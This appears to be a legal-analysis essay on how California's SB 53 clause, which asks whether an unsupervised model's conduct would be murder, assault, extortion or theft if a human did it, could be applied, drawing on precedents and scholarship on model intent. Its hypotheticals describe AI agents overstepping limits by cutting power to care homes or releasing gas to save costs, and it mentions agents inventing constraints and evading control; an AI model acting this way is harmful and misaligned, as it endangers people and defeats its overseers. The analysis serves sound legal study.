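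Nominal oversight does much less to help a developer avoid the planning duties, because the developer has to consider how customers will actually use a model when it assesses the model's risks. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A developer with figures like these can foresee that its model will often act without anyone approving each step, whatever the product's default settings.

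Officials could narrow the uncertainty before a disaster forces a court to do it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, recommends this for unclear terms in California's new AI laws, though the SB 53 term discussed there is "frontier model". New York may be better placed to act because, according to Cybersecurity Law Report, its amended law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office could start with California's privacy test and add that the human must be able to step in before the harm occurs.

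## Treating an act as if a human had committed it: older legal examples

When nobody was meaningfully overseeing a model, whoever applies the autonomous-conduct clause has to imagine a human doing what the model did. Lawyers are used to this kind of exercise from legal fictions, which are statements that a court or legislature treats as true for a limited purpose, even though everyone knows they are false. In *Mostyn v Fabrigas* (1774), a man sued the governor of Minorca in London for imprisoning him on the island. English procedure required his claim to name a place in England, so his lawyers wrote that Minorca was in the London parish of St Mary-le-Bow, and the judges did not let the governor dispute it. The fiction allowed an English court to hear the claim and had no other effect.

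The human-substitution test is milder, because applying it only requires supposing that the actor was human, not declaring that a model is human. Legislators have written many tests of this form about other facts, such as the actor's age or the country where the act took place. The hard part is usually deciding what else changes along with the supposed fact. A human in the model's place would have eyes, would read more slowly and might know less, and the clause doesn't specify whether any of that matters.

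### Changing the age or the place

The federal definition of juvenile delinquency, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *18 U.S.C. §5031* (2023), covers violations of federal law by people under 18 "which would have been a crime if committed by an adult". This comparison changes only the child's age, keeping the act and its circumstances the same, and the natural reading is that it also keeps the child's intentions and beliefs. Suppose a 15-year-old takes a stranger's backpack, thinking it is her own. An adult with the same belief would not be guilty of theft, so she has not committed a theft that counts as delinquency. An adult with better judgment might have checked the name tag, but holding that against her would mean treating her as if she had intended to steal.

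The purpose is limited, as in the Minorca case. The lawyer Norton Tooby cites a line of federal appeals decisions holding that a finding of delinquency determines a young person's status and is not a conviction. The frontier AI laws likewise use definitions of crimes to classify events without convicting anyone.

The federal definition also separately covers violations of section 922(x), which bans most handgun possession by minors. Adults can generally own handguns, so treating the minor as an adult would make the offense disappear. Because of this weakness in the method, Congress had to name the offense separately. SB 53 also lists evasion of control separately, and a human employee who disobeys an employer and leaves commits no crime either.

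Other laws treat an act as if it had happened in a different place. A country that receives an extradition request will usually hand over the suspect only if the conduct would also be a crime under its own law, a requirement known as dual criminality. The suspect's act and state of mind stay the same, but some of the circumstances may have to change. If the offense is lying under oath to a French judge, it makes little sense to imagine the same lie in Texas without also replacing the French judge with a Texan one.

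The federal definition of international terrorism, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *18 U.S.C. Chapter 113B* (2017), also hypothetically changes where the act took place. It covers violent or dangerous acts that break federal or state criminal law, or would have if committed under American jurisdiction. The real attacker must presumably have had whatever mental state that crime requires. The definition also requires a further purpose, such as intimidating a civilian population, but the acts need only "appear to be intended" to achieve it. If SB 53 had used similar words, an investigator could have asked whether a model's conduct appeared to be intended to kill, without first deciding whether a model can intend anything.

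### Compensating victims when nobody can be guilty

Laws that compensate crime victims often count acts by attackers who are too young or too ill for a court to convict, because their victims are just as badly hurt.

California's version, in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* (2025), counts an act that would be a misdemeanor or felony if it had been committed "in California by a competent adult". This changes the place, the age and the mental capacity. The definition doesn't mention what the competent adult believes, which can decide the case. Suppose a man with severe delusions hits his neighbor with a hammer, convinced that he is breaking a statue. A competent adult with the same belief would not have intended to hit a person, so there would be no assault, but one who knew he was hitting a person would be guilty. The second reading probably fits the law better, since the law's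 purpose is to pay victims and its text expressly replaces the attacker's capacity.

Britain's rules are more explicit. The *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012* pays people injured by a "crime of violence", which normally requires an intentional or reckless act. Accidental and negligent injuries don't count, according to the *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012 Guidance*. In exceptional cases, officials may still count an attack by someone whose insanity made them incapable of intent or recklessness, or by a child too young to be prosecuted who understood what the attack would do.

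Under these exceptions, officials can overlook the missing mental element when the attacker was insane, but they have to examine what the child understood. SB 53 contains neither rule, though a legislature could apply either one to a model. Under the insanity rule, a harm could count even if the model had no mind that the law recognizes, while the rule for children would require someone to show that the model understood what it was doing.

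Under the British scheme, an injury from an animal attack counts only if someone used the animal with intent to injure a person. The scheme doesn't treat the animal's act as if a human had committed it. A legal digest's entry on *Jones v First Tier Tribunal (Social Entitlement Chamber)* mentions an older case, decided in 2012, in which a dog chased a 14-year-old cyclist into the path of a car. The dog was known to be aggressive, but the compensation authority initially rejected the boy's claim.

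A dog is in some ways a better comparison for an AI agent than a child is, because it acts by itself, pursues things and isn't human. But under the 2012 scheme, officials look for a human who used the dog as a weapon. They don't consider what crime a human would have committed by chasing the boy. SB 53's clause is for cases where there may be no such person to find, so the usual legal treatment of animals is of little help there.

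### A man who ran into traffic

At about 2:20 a.m. on January 18, 2005, Gareth Jones was driving a gritter, a vehicle that treats icy roads, near the Dartford Crossing east of London. Barry Hughes ran into the next lane, turned to face an oncoming truck and raised his arms. The truck's driver braked but hit and killed Hughes. The back of the truck swung into the gritter, and the collision threw Jones onto the road, leaving him in need of full-time care.

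Jones's mother applied for compensation on his behalf under an earlier version of the British scheme, which also required a crime of violence. Suicide is not a crime in England, so Jones's lawyers argued that Hughes had committed the crime of inflicting grievous bodily harm. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Jones (by Caldwell) v First Tier Tribunal and Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority* (2013) that a person commits this crime only if they intend or actually foresee some physical harm to someone else.

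Nobody had to imagine a different actor, because Hughes was a man and the criminal law could have covered him. The case still resembles the AI clause in that officials had to decide whether a crime had happened in order to classify an injury, with nobody on trial or left to question.

The tribunal that first heard the appeal thought Hughes had probably meant to kill himself and may have been careless about other people. It was not satisfied that he intended to hurt them or foresaw that he might, so it refused the claim. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because it thought it highly improbable that anyone could run into traffic on a busy motorway without at least foreseeing an accident and injuries to other road users.

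In April 2013 the UK Supreme Court restored the refusal. It held that what Hughes had foreseen was a question of fact for the tribunal, which had applied the right test and was entitled to reach its conclusion. The justices also held that inflicting grievous bodily harm is always a crime of violence, so the result depended entirely on whether the tribunal was satisfied about Hughes's state of mind.

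One of the justices, Lord Carnwath, compared the case with an earlier one, *Fuller*, in which a man had jumped in front of a truck traveling at 50 miles an hour. A different tribunal had found that man reckless because he "should have foreseen" that somebody might get hurt. Carnwath explained that this was the wrong test, since the man had to have actually foreseen it. The two men had done much the same thing, but the *Fuller* tribunal judged what the man ought to have realized, the other tribunal judged what was in the man's own mind, and they reached opposite results.

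The Supreme Court therefore kept the real actor's mental state as part of the test, even though no punishment was at stake. This is some evidence that a law cannot treat the mental state as a formality just because it convicts nobody. The evidence is not strong, because the British scheme referred to an actual crime, whereas SB 53 refers to a hypothetical one. Jones had to show that there had been a crime, so when nobody could establish the mental state, the lack of evidence counted against him.

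By the time of the ruling, the government had replaced the general test with a narrower one for new claims involving suicide, a situation that kept causing problems. Under the *Criminal Injuries Compensation Scheme 2012*, an injury from someone's suicide counts only if that person intended to injure somebody else. Even proof that Hughes had foreseen the collision would not meet this test.

### Vehicles without drivers

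The closest precedent for the AI clause is Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle driving itself with an authorized feature "commits a traffic infraction" under the Act if it does anything that would be an offense "were an individual in control of it". Conduct that would make someone liable to a road traffic penalty charge also counts. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* paraphrases the test as what would be an offense "if it were done by a human", which is close to SB 53's wording. The test changes only the driver and keeps the road, the traffic and the vehicle's movements the same.

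Unlike SB 53, the Act also has a rule about mental state. People applying the test must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state of the notional individual", so an offense that requires proof of intent or knowledge does not count. Running a red light does count, because a human driver can commit that offense without meaning to. Dangerous driving can probably count too, since British law mainly compares the driving with that of a competent and careful driver.

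The government can respond to an infraction by ordering the company responsible for the self-driving system to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. A person in the driver's seat who was not controlling the vehicle is generally immune from prosecution for how it drove itself. The definition of a traffic infraction also applies before a vehicle reaches the road, because the vehicle must be able to drive itself "legally", with an acceptably low risk of committing one. British officials will therefore use the imagined driver both to judge a risk in advance and to classify an event afterwards, as developers must do with the imagined human in SB 53. The definition was not yet in force as of July 2026, so no cases have applied it.

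The British solution would not work for the four crimes in the AI clause. If nothing could be proved about the mental state of someone who killed 60 people, a court would have no basis for calling the deaths murder. It could not establish theft or extortion either, because both depend on what the person was trying to do. The British drafters could leave out mental state because so many traffic offenses do not require proof of it.

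California took a different approach to driverless cars. The Miami Herald (2026), in a story from the Los Angeles Times, reported that for years these cars escaped penalties that human drivers would have faced for breaking traffic laws. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lets a police officer issue a notice for an alleged traffic violation "by an autonomous vehicle" while the technology is engaged. The law treats the car itself as the violator, without an imagined driver or any mention of a mental state.

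Notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance began on July 1, 2026. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives manufacturers 72 hours to forward a notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car was driving dangerously and requested a priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit. A notice doesn't create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can dispute the alleged violation.

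Naming the machine as the violator works because traffic rules mostly concern where a vehicle was and what it did there. But some of California's rules apply to "the driver", so an officer may still have to imagine one. In SB 53, the legislature used the names of crimes, which brought in whatever those crimes require. It could likewise have described the harmful conduct directly, for example as taking property without the owner's permission.

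### Which human to imagine

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) describes the imagined person only as "a human". Legislators must have meant a competent adult, as in the state's victim compensation law, because if the human could be a toddler, no act would ever count. But that adult could be either someone with the model's information, speed and instructions or an ordinary person doing the same job.

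Suppose an agent is running a chemical plant overnight, unsupervised. It releases toxic gas into a storage building to relieve pressure in a tank, and 60 people die. Before acting, the agent had gone through 40,000 maintenance messages in under a minute, one of which mentioned that a night crew had moved into the building. An ordinary operator would have checked the shift schedule, which listed the building as empty.

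A human who understood that message and released the gas anyway could be guilty of murder, even without wanting anyone to die. An ordinary operator relying on the schedule would have caused an accident, so the deaths would count under the clause in the first case but not in the second. The results could be reversed if the agent had no camera and no message about the crew, but an ordinary operator would have seen people through a window, because then only the ordinary operator could be guilty of murder.

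Using an ordinary person as the standard has practical advantages. A developer has only days to report an incident, and picturing a normal plant operator is easier than reconstructing everything a model had read. Applying the same standard to every model would also make results easier to compare. And a company could not excuse a disaster by saying it had given its model no way to see the victims.

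That last advantage supports a rule about carelessness, but murder is not a crime of carelessness. Deciding that someone committed murder because an ordinary person would have noticed the danger repeats the mistake in *Fuller*. An ordinary person also couldn't do much of what makes agents worrying, such as reading 40,000 messages in a minute or writing individual threats to 5,000 people in an hour. The clause refers to "the conduct" the model engaged in, but the conduct is no longer the same if the imagined human has to work at human speed.

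Reaction speed causes a similar problem in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Suppose a child runs into the road so close to a self-driving car that no human could brake in time, but the car's system could. If the imagined driver has human reflexes, hitting the child may not count as an infraction. That might be tolerable in a law meant to hold automated cars to existing traffic rules, but it would be a strange way to assess frontier models, whose unusual abilities are the reason for having a separate law.

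The better reading is that the hypothetical human has the model's information, speed and instructions. The delinquency and terrorism laws change the fact they name and appear to leave the others unchanged. California's compensation law changes more, but does so expressly, by requiring a competent adult. SB 53 expressly changes only who acted. Keeping the instructions also produces sensible results for theft. An employee who moves money because the boss has convincingly lied about who owns it is normally not a thief, and it would be odd to call an AI agent's transfer theft when the agent acted on the same lie.

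This reading requires deciding what counts as the model's information. A frontier model has learned from more text than any human could read, so a human with all of that knowledge would be an expert in nearly everything. It seems reasonable to include what the model received during the task and the general knowledge it can reliably use. Counting only what it received would be simpler but too narrow, because a model that can explain exactly why a gas is lethal shouldn't be treated like an ignorant human just because no message during the task mentioned it. Specifying the human's information still leaves open whether the human also has the model's aims or simply whatever guilty mind the crime requires.

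### When there may be no mind to carry over

One objection to relying on these precedents is that all of them except the vehicle laws classify the acts of humans. The teenager had a belief about the backpack. Hughes either foresaw the danger to other drivers or didn't, even if nobody could find out which. When a law supposes a different age or location for the actor, the imagined person can keep the real one's mind. A model may have no mind, in which case anyone applying the test would be inventing one. The vehicle laws do cover nonhuman actors, but they avoid the question of mental state. None of the precedents combines a nonhuman actor with crimes that depend on a guilty mind, as the AI clause does.

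A company has no mind of its own, but American courts convict companies of crimes that require intent, usually by treating an employee's intent as the company's. The autonomous-conduct clause covers cases where no human was meaningfully supervising the model, so there may be no employee whose intent could be used this way.

The objection is right that the precedents can't supply the missing mental state, but that alone doesn't make the clause unworkable. Under the British compensation scheme, an attack can count even if the attacker was incapable of forming the required mental element, so a legislature can decide that the harm matters more than the missing state of mind. But the scheme has an explicit exception for such cases, and a court would need a good reason to read one into SB 53.

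Courts also never observe a mind directly. The tribunal in Jones's case had to infer what Hughes was thinking from records of the vehicles' speeds, a statement from the truck driver and a police investigator's evidence. Investigators of an AI incident may have much better records, including the agent's instructions and every action it took. This reduces the difference between the human and AI cases but does not remove it. The tribunal knew that Hughes had an ordinary human mind, though it lacked direct evidence of what he was thinking. With a model, investigators could agree on everything it did and still disagree about whether any of it amounts to intending or foreseeing a death.

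## Intent, recklessness and gross negligence when the actor is a model

Murder, assault, extortion and theft all depend on the offender's mental state, and scholars disagree about whether a model has an equivalent. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) gives the example of a person who hands a controversial decision to an AI system to avoid blame. It leaves open whether to examine the person's mental state or the model's, and what criteria would work for either.

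SB 53 also doesn't specify whether the model itself must have the mental state a crime requires, or how anyone could tell. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed did mention mental states, but it used them only to select which crimes could count and didn't answer either question.

### Sixty deaths in twelve care homes

Suppose an electricity utility tells an agent to cut costs and leaves it running over a freezing weekend. The agent disconnects twelve rural care homes. The heating and the oxygen machines stop, and 60 residents die before anyone at the utility looks at a screen. Whether a human who did this would be a murderer depends on what the agent's records show:

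- **Purpose.** The utility owes each resident a lifetime payment toward medical electricity. The agent disconnects the homes so that the residents will die and the payments will stop.
- **Knowledge.** The agent only wants to save the cost of supplying the homes, but it has worked out that residents on oxygen will almost certainly die.
- **Recklessness.** The agent notes that some residents may depend on electrical equipment, and goes ahead without checking the utility's register of vulnerable customers.
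- **Gross negligence.** The agent never considers who is in the buildings, although any competent employee would have checked the register.
- **Mistake.** The agent checks the register, which wrongly lists all twelve homes as closed.

Anyone applying the human-substitution test has to decide where the imagined human's mental state comes from. At least five answers are possible, and they give very different results.

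| Where the mental state comes from | Versions that would count as murder |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, because models have no mental states | None |
| An assumption, so that the conduct alone is enough | All five, even the mistake |
| The model's behavior, as with a human suspect | Purpose, knowledge and the worst cases of recklessness |
| An objective standard, such as what a reasonable person would have foreseen | All except the mistake |
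| The developer or user | None, unless one of them wanted or foresaw the deaths |

### If models have no mental states

The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) write in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents "do not have intentions in the way that humans do". They worry that laws based on intention might therefore protect people who use AI from liability, and they propose ways to prevent that. But a developer could accept their premise, ignore their proposals, and argue that because a model cannot intend anything, its conduct can never amount to murder and there is nothing to report.

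This argument fails because SB 53's test is what the conduct would be if a human had committed it. A model's lack of a mind therefore doesn't settle whether its conduct meets the test. California's Civil Code also contains the maxim that "an interpretation which gives effect is preferred to one which makes void". If no model's conduct could meet the test, naming the four crimes would have no effect. The clause would still cover cyberattacks, but the legislature listed the crimes as an alternative and must have expected them to add something.

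The maxim is less helpful for choosing among the other four answers, since each of them would let at least some harms count.

### If the conduct alone is enough

A simple solution is to assume that the imagined human has whatever guilty mind the crime requires. An investigator would then only have to show that the agent caused the deaths. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 suggested this approach by referring to an imagined human acting "with the necessary mental state".

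When comparing a program's conduct with a human's, it is easy to assume without noticing that the human knew something the program may not have known. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes Random Darknet Shopper, a program that artists gave $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. Abbott and Sarch write that a natural person in the United States could have faced prosecution for the same thing. That is true of someone who knew what they were buying, but someone who ordered a mystery package and received Ecstasy would have a good defense.

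For the four crimes, the assumption would erase distinctions that their names mark. Sending a billion dollars to the wrong account and stealing it can look the same from outside. If the imagined human always intends to steal, every large enough payment error by an unsupervised agent could count as theft, and the care-home deaths would count as murder even though the register was wrong. Legislators who wanted that result could have covered any death or loss that an unsupervised model causes. The legislators also dropped the words about the necessary mental state, but this is weak evidence because nobody recorded why.

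Ignoring the mental state makes more sense when a company is designing or testing a model. O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers build agents to obey at least the most important laws, and they consider what this would mean if agents have no mental states. Their example is the crime of making a false written statement to obtain property. An agent that never makes such statements complies with the law whether or not it can know that a statement is false. They point out that the public has more reason to care whether agents make harmful false statements than whether the agents are morally guilty. A utility could likewise test whether an agent ever disconnects occupied care homes, without asking why it does so, but after a disaster the reason distinguishes a murder from an accident.

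### Inferring a mental state from what the model did

Courts infer what human defendants were thinking from what they did and knew. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would do the same for AI. His *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) sets out three models of liability, one of which holds the AI system itself directly liable. In a passage that Abbott and Sarch quote, he argues that if an AI meets all the requirements of an offense, "external and internal", there is no reason not to impose criminal liability on it. Kingston's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) discusses Hallevy's work and notes that attributing an action to an AI system is relatively simple, but assigning it a guilty mind is much harder.

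Many of the objections to Hallevy's proposal concern punishment. Abbott and Sarch study "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They find a coherent case for punishing the AI but conclude that the drawbacks are too great. For example, punishment could cause conceptual confusion or encourage people to grant AI systems rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with more civil liability. Gervais and Nay (2026) add in *The Phantom Agent* that nobody can punish, deter or shame an AI system, so treating it as guilty would distribute responsibility worse than holding the people behind it responsible.

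These are good reasons not to put a model on trial, but SB 53 doesn't do that, so the model doesn't have to deserve blame. It only has to have had something that functions as an intention or a belief.

O'Keefe and colleagues think it is plausible that a model can have intentions. They find persuasive the view that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do things that further a goal and avoid things that frustrate it. A model could have such a disposition without having any experiences. They give the example of an agent that repeatedly tries to persuade a vulnerable person to send money to the agent's user. This behavior is hard to describe without saying that the agent was trying to get the money. They would let whoever decides the facts consider everything that shaped the agent's behavior, including its instructions, training and reasoning.

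They acknowledge an objection from the debate over corporate crime. Jurors know how human behavior relates to human thoughts, but their intuitions may be unreliable for something that isn't human. A person who cuts off a care home in winter and ignores the phone has almost certainly realized that someone could die. An agent that does the same might have left the calls unanswered because it was never connected to the phone system. This is a reason to be careful when inferring an agent's mental state from its behavior, but it doesn't show that the inference is impossible.

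Gervais and Nay offer some experimental support. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a small web server while files, permissions and settings kept failing. It changed its methods but never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In 100 simulated negotiations between pairs of agents, the agents invented budget limits that weren't in their instructions. Courts often treat such persistence and adaptation in humans as signs of purpose. But the trials mainly show that an agent can keep pursuing the goal it was given. In the care-home case, everyone would agree the agent was trying to save money, and the dispute would be about whether it also meant or expected people to die.

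Gervais and Nay also list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how much initiative the system takes;
- how persistently it pursues a goal;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how hard its behavior is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

Of Gervais and Nay's factors, initiative and persistence are evidence of what a model was trying to do, while the others are mostly reasons to hold somebody responsible. An agent that works in a hospital is more dangerous than one in a warehouse, but that doesn't make it more likely to have meant to kill. Gervais and Nay accept that conduct could count as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one, so their factors can't be used unchanged as a test for murder.

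### Rhode Island's presumption

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), a bill with a more definite rule, would make developers of the largest models pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. It would apply if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a civil wrong such as battery) or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind", but only if neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

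Under the bill, a judge or jury assesses an AI system's mental state by considering a natural person who took similar actions in similar circumstances. If that person would more likely than not have had the relevant mental state, the law presumes that the AI system had it too. The developer can offer evidence to rebut the presumption, but it can't argue that AI systems are "incapable of having mental states".

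In the care-home case, a person who had read that the residents were on oxygen and then cut the power would have known that they might die. The law would presume that the agent knew this too. The developer could rebut this presumption with logs showing that the agent never opened the file that mentioned the oxygen. It is sensible to put this burden on the developer because it usually has the best access to the evidence.

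The bill covers conduct that would be a tort or a crime, but its presumption applies only to torts. For crimes, the bill removes the argument that models have no minds but provides no method for determining a model's mental state. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), the sponsors say they are concerned with "accidental harms", meaning harms the user never intended. A harm can therefore be an accident for every human involved and still resemble an intentional wrong by the model. SB 53's clause addresses the same situation.

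A second version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), keeps the presumption but is no longer limited to the largest models or to people who weren't using the system.

SB 53 contains no such presumption, and a court probably shouldn't invent one. The court could still infer the model's aims and beliefs from all the evidence, as courts ordinarily do. This approach fits the text better than the alternatives because it gives the names of the crimes their usual meaning and counts some harms without treating every accident as a crime.

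### A formal test of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define a model's intention more precisely. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) assumes that intent "does not require a human brain to exist" and could plausibly exist in an AI. One practical reason to define it is that developers presumably want algorithms that don't intend to commit crimes.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a test based on what would have changed the agent's preferred choice. Suppose an agent chose option X over option Y. To find out whether it meant to affect some outcome, imagine that the outcome would be the same whichever option it chose. If Y would then have been at least as good for the agent's goals, the outcome was part of the reason for choosing X. In symbols,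 with U standing for how well the agent expects an option to serve its goals:

U(X) ≤ U(Y, with the outcome fixed as it would be under X)

The outcomes in the test must also be the smallest set that makes this true, which excludes irrelevant side effects. To intend a particular result, the agent must also consider it possible and rate it at least as highly as the other results it thinks the action could have.

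In one version of the care-home case, the agent knows people will die but only wants to save money on supply. Suppose disconnecting the homes saves $3 million and the agent's goals give no weight to deaths.

1. Disconnecting scores 3 and staying connected scores 0, so the agent disconnects.
2. Fix the savings at $3 million whatever the agent does. Staying connected now also scores 3, so the agent has no reason to disconnect. It intended the savings.
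3. Fix the deaths at 60 whatever the agent does, and let the savings vary again. Disconnecting still scores 3 and staying connected still scores 0. The agent would disconnect anyway, so it didn't intend the deaths.

The answer changes if the utility saves the $3 million only because its lifetime payments stop when residents die. If 60 residents die under either option, the payments stop even if the homes stay connected, so both options score 3. This means the deaths were part of the agent's reason for disconnecting the homes. The agent also prefers 60 deaths to fewer, because each death saves money. It therefore intended to kill the residents as a means of cutting costs, although it had nothing against them.

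This test is stricter than the law often is. Ayres and Balkin cite a tort rule that treats someone who knows harm is substantially certain, and goes ahead, as having desired it. Ashton's paper separately defines this indirect intention, which lawyers call oblique intent. Under that definition, the deaths in the first calculation could also be intentional if the agent was sure enough that they would happen.

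Applying the formula requires knowing the agent's goals and what it thought would happen. An agent built on a language model usually has no list of scores that investigators could consult. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) develops a related definition and uses it to infer intentions from behavior, including that of language models. For example, investigators could rerun the agent with the savings already guaranteed and see whether it still cut off the homes. This would be useful evidence, but the agent might not behave in a rerun as it did on the night.

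### Replacing the mental state with an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume that AI programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions", which would avoid any need to look inside the model. Where a law requires a human to have been reckless or to have acted knowingly or on purpose, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and use AI programs to act reasonably.

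They argue that the law's main reason for examining what people actually thought is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in an online threats case must show that the defendant had some understanding that the messages were threatening. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. A model has no freedom to protect and won't censor itself out of fear, so this reason for examining mental states doesn't apply to it.

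The argument is persuasive as a recommendation to legislators, especially for a clause under which nobody is convicted. As a reading of SB 53, it has the same problem as the British tribunal's decision in *Fuller*. A person who causes a death that any reasonable person would have foreseen is not necessarily a murderer. In the care-home case, presuming that the agent intended every foreseeable result would turn gross negligence into murder. The legislature could have written a clause about foreseeable deaths, but it named a crime that usually requires more than foreseeability.

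Ayres and Balkin don't always think a human is the right comparison. If a language model makes up crimes and attributes them to someone, they would compare it to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research its subject as a journalist would. This reasoning would count against human substitution in general, but it is less convincing for an agent that searches records, makes a plan and detects when the plan fails, since that is much closer to what an employee does.

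O'Keefe et al. suggest a narrower objective standard. An AI agent would have committed a crime if it did the prohibited act when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive abilities as the agent would have expected the harm. They suggest marking such crimes with an asterisk to distinguish them from the human versions, or writing a separate criminal code for AI agents. This rightly treats "murder*" as a different crime from ordinary murder, which is the crime SB 53 names.

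### Borrowing the developer's or user's mind

Another option is to look at what the people behind the model intended or knew. The best-known case on whose knowledge counts when an algorithm acts is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fault on it caused B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine canceled the trades and argued that the contracts were invalid because the traders on the other side had been mistaken about the price. That argument could succeed only if B2C2 knew about the mistake.

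The trades were automatic, so no human at B2C2 knew about them when they happened. The majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. He had set extreme prices as a fallback, but he hadn't done so to exploit other people's mistakes, so B2C2 won. One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades, which is closer to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend.

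The majority's approach made sense for a program that always does the same thing with the same input, because the programmer had in effect made its decisions in advance. It fits a frontier model poorly. Nobody at the developer or the utility decided to disconnect the care homes, so nobody's earlier state of mind would explain the disconnection.

Two of Hallevy's models also depend on humans. In "perpetration via another", a person uses the AI as an innocent instrument, as a criminal might use a small child. The other applies when the AI's crime was a natural and probable consequence of what a person did. Gervais and Nay likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, as the law often attributes an employee's conduct to the employer when the employee injures someone at work.

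Scholars disagree somewhat about how often this would make a person criminally responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction and the user can't always foresee them. This could change as people learn more about the harms agents cause, and Gervais and Nay think it is already changing. They argue that recklessness doesn't require foreseeing exactly how the harm will happen. A company may have consciously taken an unjustifiable risk if it knows its agent keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles and still releases it into a dangerous setting without good safeguards. They would also let courts hold it against a company if it deliberately avoided testing the agent.

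If the utility had seen its agent ignore customers' safety in earlier tests, a prosecutor might have a case against the people who left it running. But they would be answering for their own decision to use the agent, while SB 53's test concerns what the model did without meaningful supervision. If a harm counted only when some human had a guilty mind, the clause would miss most of the cases with no human perpetrator, which it seems best suited to cover. Companies would also benefit from not thinking about what their agents might do.

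Attributing a human's mental state to the agent is more useful when someone deceives the agent. Suppose a criminal wants the residents dead and tells the agent that the homes are empty and the disconnection is a drill. Given the information it had, the agent has made an innocent mistake, but under criminal law the criminal has murdered 60 people. A court could reasonably treat the agent's conduct as part of that murder, as it would if the criminal had tricked an employee. However, the tricked employee would not be guilty, so a strict reading of the human-substitution test would exclude the deaths.

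### Does a model consciously disregard a risk?

Recklessness is harder to apply to a model than intention, because a reckless person has to "consciously" disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In the reckless version of the care-home case, the risk was substantial because frail people were losing heat and perhaps oxygen in freezing weather, and unjustifiable because the utility stood to save only money. The agent had also written that some residents might depend on electrical equipment, but it went ahead without checking.

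The remaining question is whether the agent consciously disregarded the risk. In criminal law, the word "consciously" distinguishes people who noticed a risk from people who didn't. If it also required an experience of ignoring the danger, nobody knows how to show that, and many people would say that models have no experiences. O'Keefe et al. think there is much less reason to doubt that AI agents can have functional mental states, such as noticing a risk, than to doubt that they can have feelings. On the functional reading, the agent was reckless if it recognized the danger, could have taken account of it and disconnected the homes anyway.

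It is harder to decide what a model has noticed. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a possible rule that a model "knows" any information it receives while working on a task, and compare it with a rule that companies have notice of what is in their own records. The rule for models would be easy to apply, but it would treat agents as aware of far too much. An agent may take in tens of thousands of messages and use only a few of them. If it were counted as knowing every line, even a single mention of oxygen machines, almost every case of carelessness would become recklessness or worse. A better rule would require some sign that the information affected the agent's reasoning or choices, or that the agent would have mentioned it if someone had asked about the danger.

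Suppose instead that the agent noticed the risk but dismissed it, writing that the homes had backup generators and that a short disconnection would be safe. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) explains that some countries call this "conscious negligence", meaning that a person foresees a harm but believes it won't happen. Under the American definition, the agent wasn't aware of a substantial risk if it was confident that the generators worked, but it was probably reckless if it recognized that they might well fail and went ahead anyway.

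Even if the utility's agent was clearly reckless, the deaths might not count under SB 53. Some reckless killings are murder, but many are only manslaughter, which SB 53 doesn't list. For the deaths to count, the agent would probably have had to show extreme disregard for human life. Under SB 1047's wording, either crime would have been enough.

### Careful by whose standard?

Gross negligence is in one way easier to apply to a model, because it doesn't require the model to have noticed anything. A human who never thought to check who was in the care homes could still be guilty of a crime if the failure was bad enough. But it is difficult to choose whose care counts as reasonable. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* identifies predictability and the need for well-defined standards of care as major obstacles to criminal liability for negligence involving AI.

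The most familiar standard is the care expected of a human who does the same job. Under Rhode Island's bills, a developer could defend itself against liability by showing that its model met "the standard of care applicable to humans who perform the same function". A competent employee at the utility would check the register before disconnecting a care home in winter, so the agent fell well short. One advantage of this standard is that industries already have training, rules and habits that show what careful work looks like.

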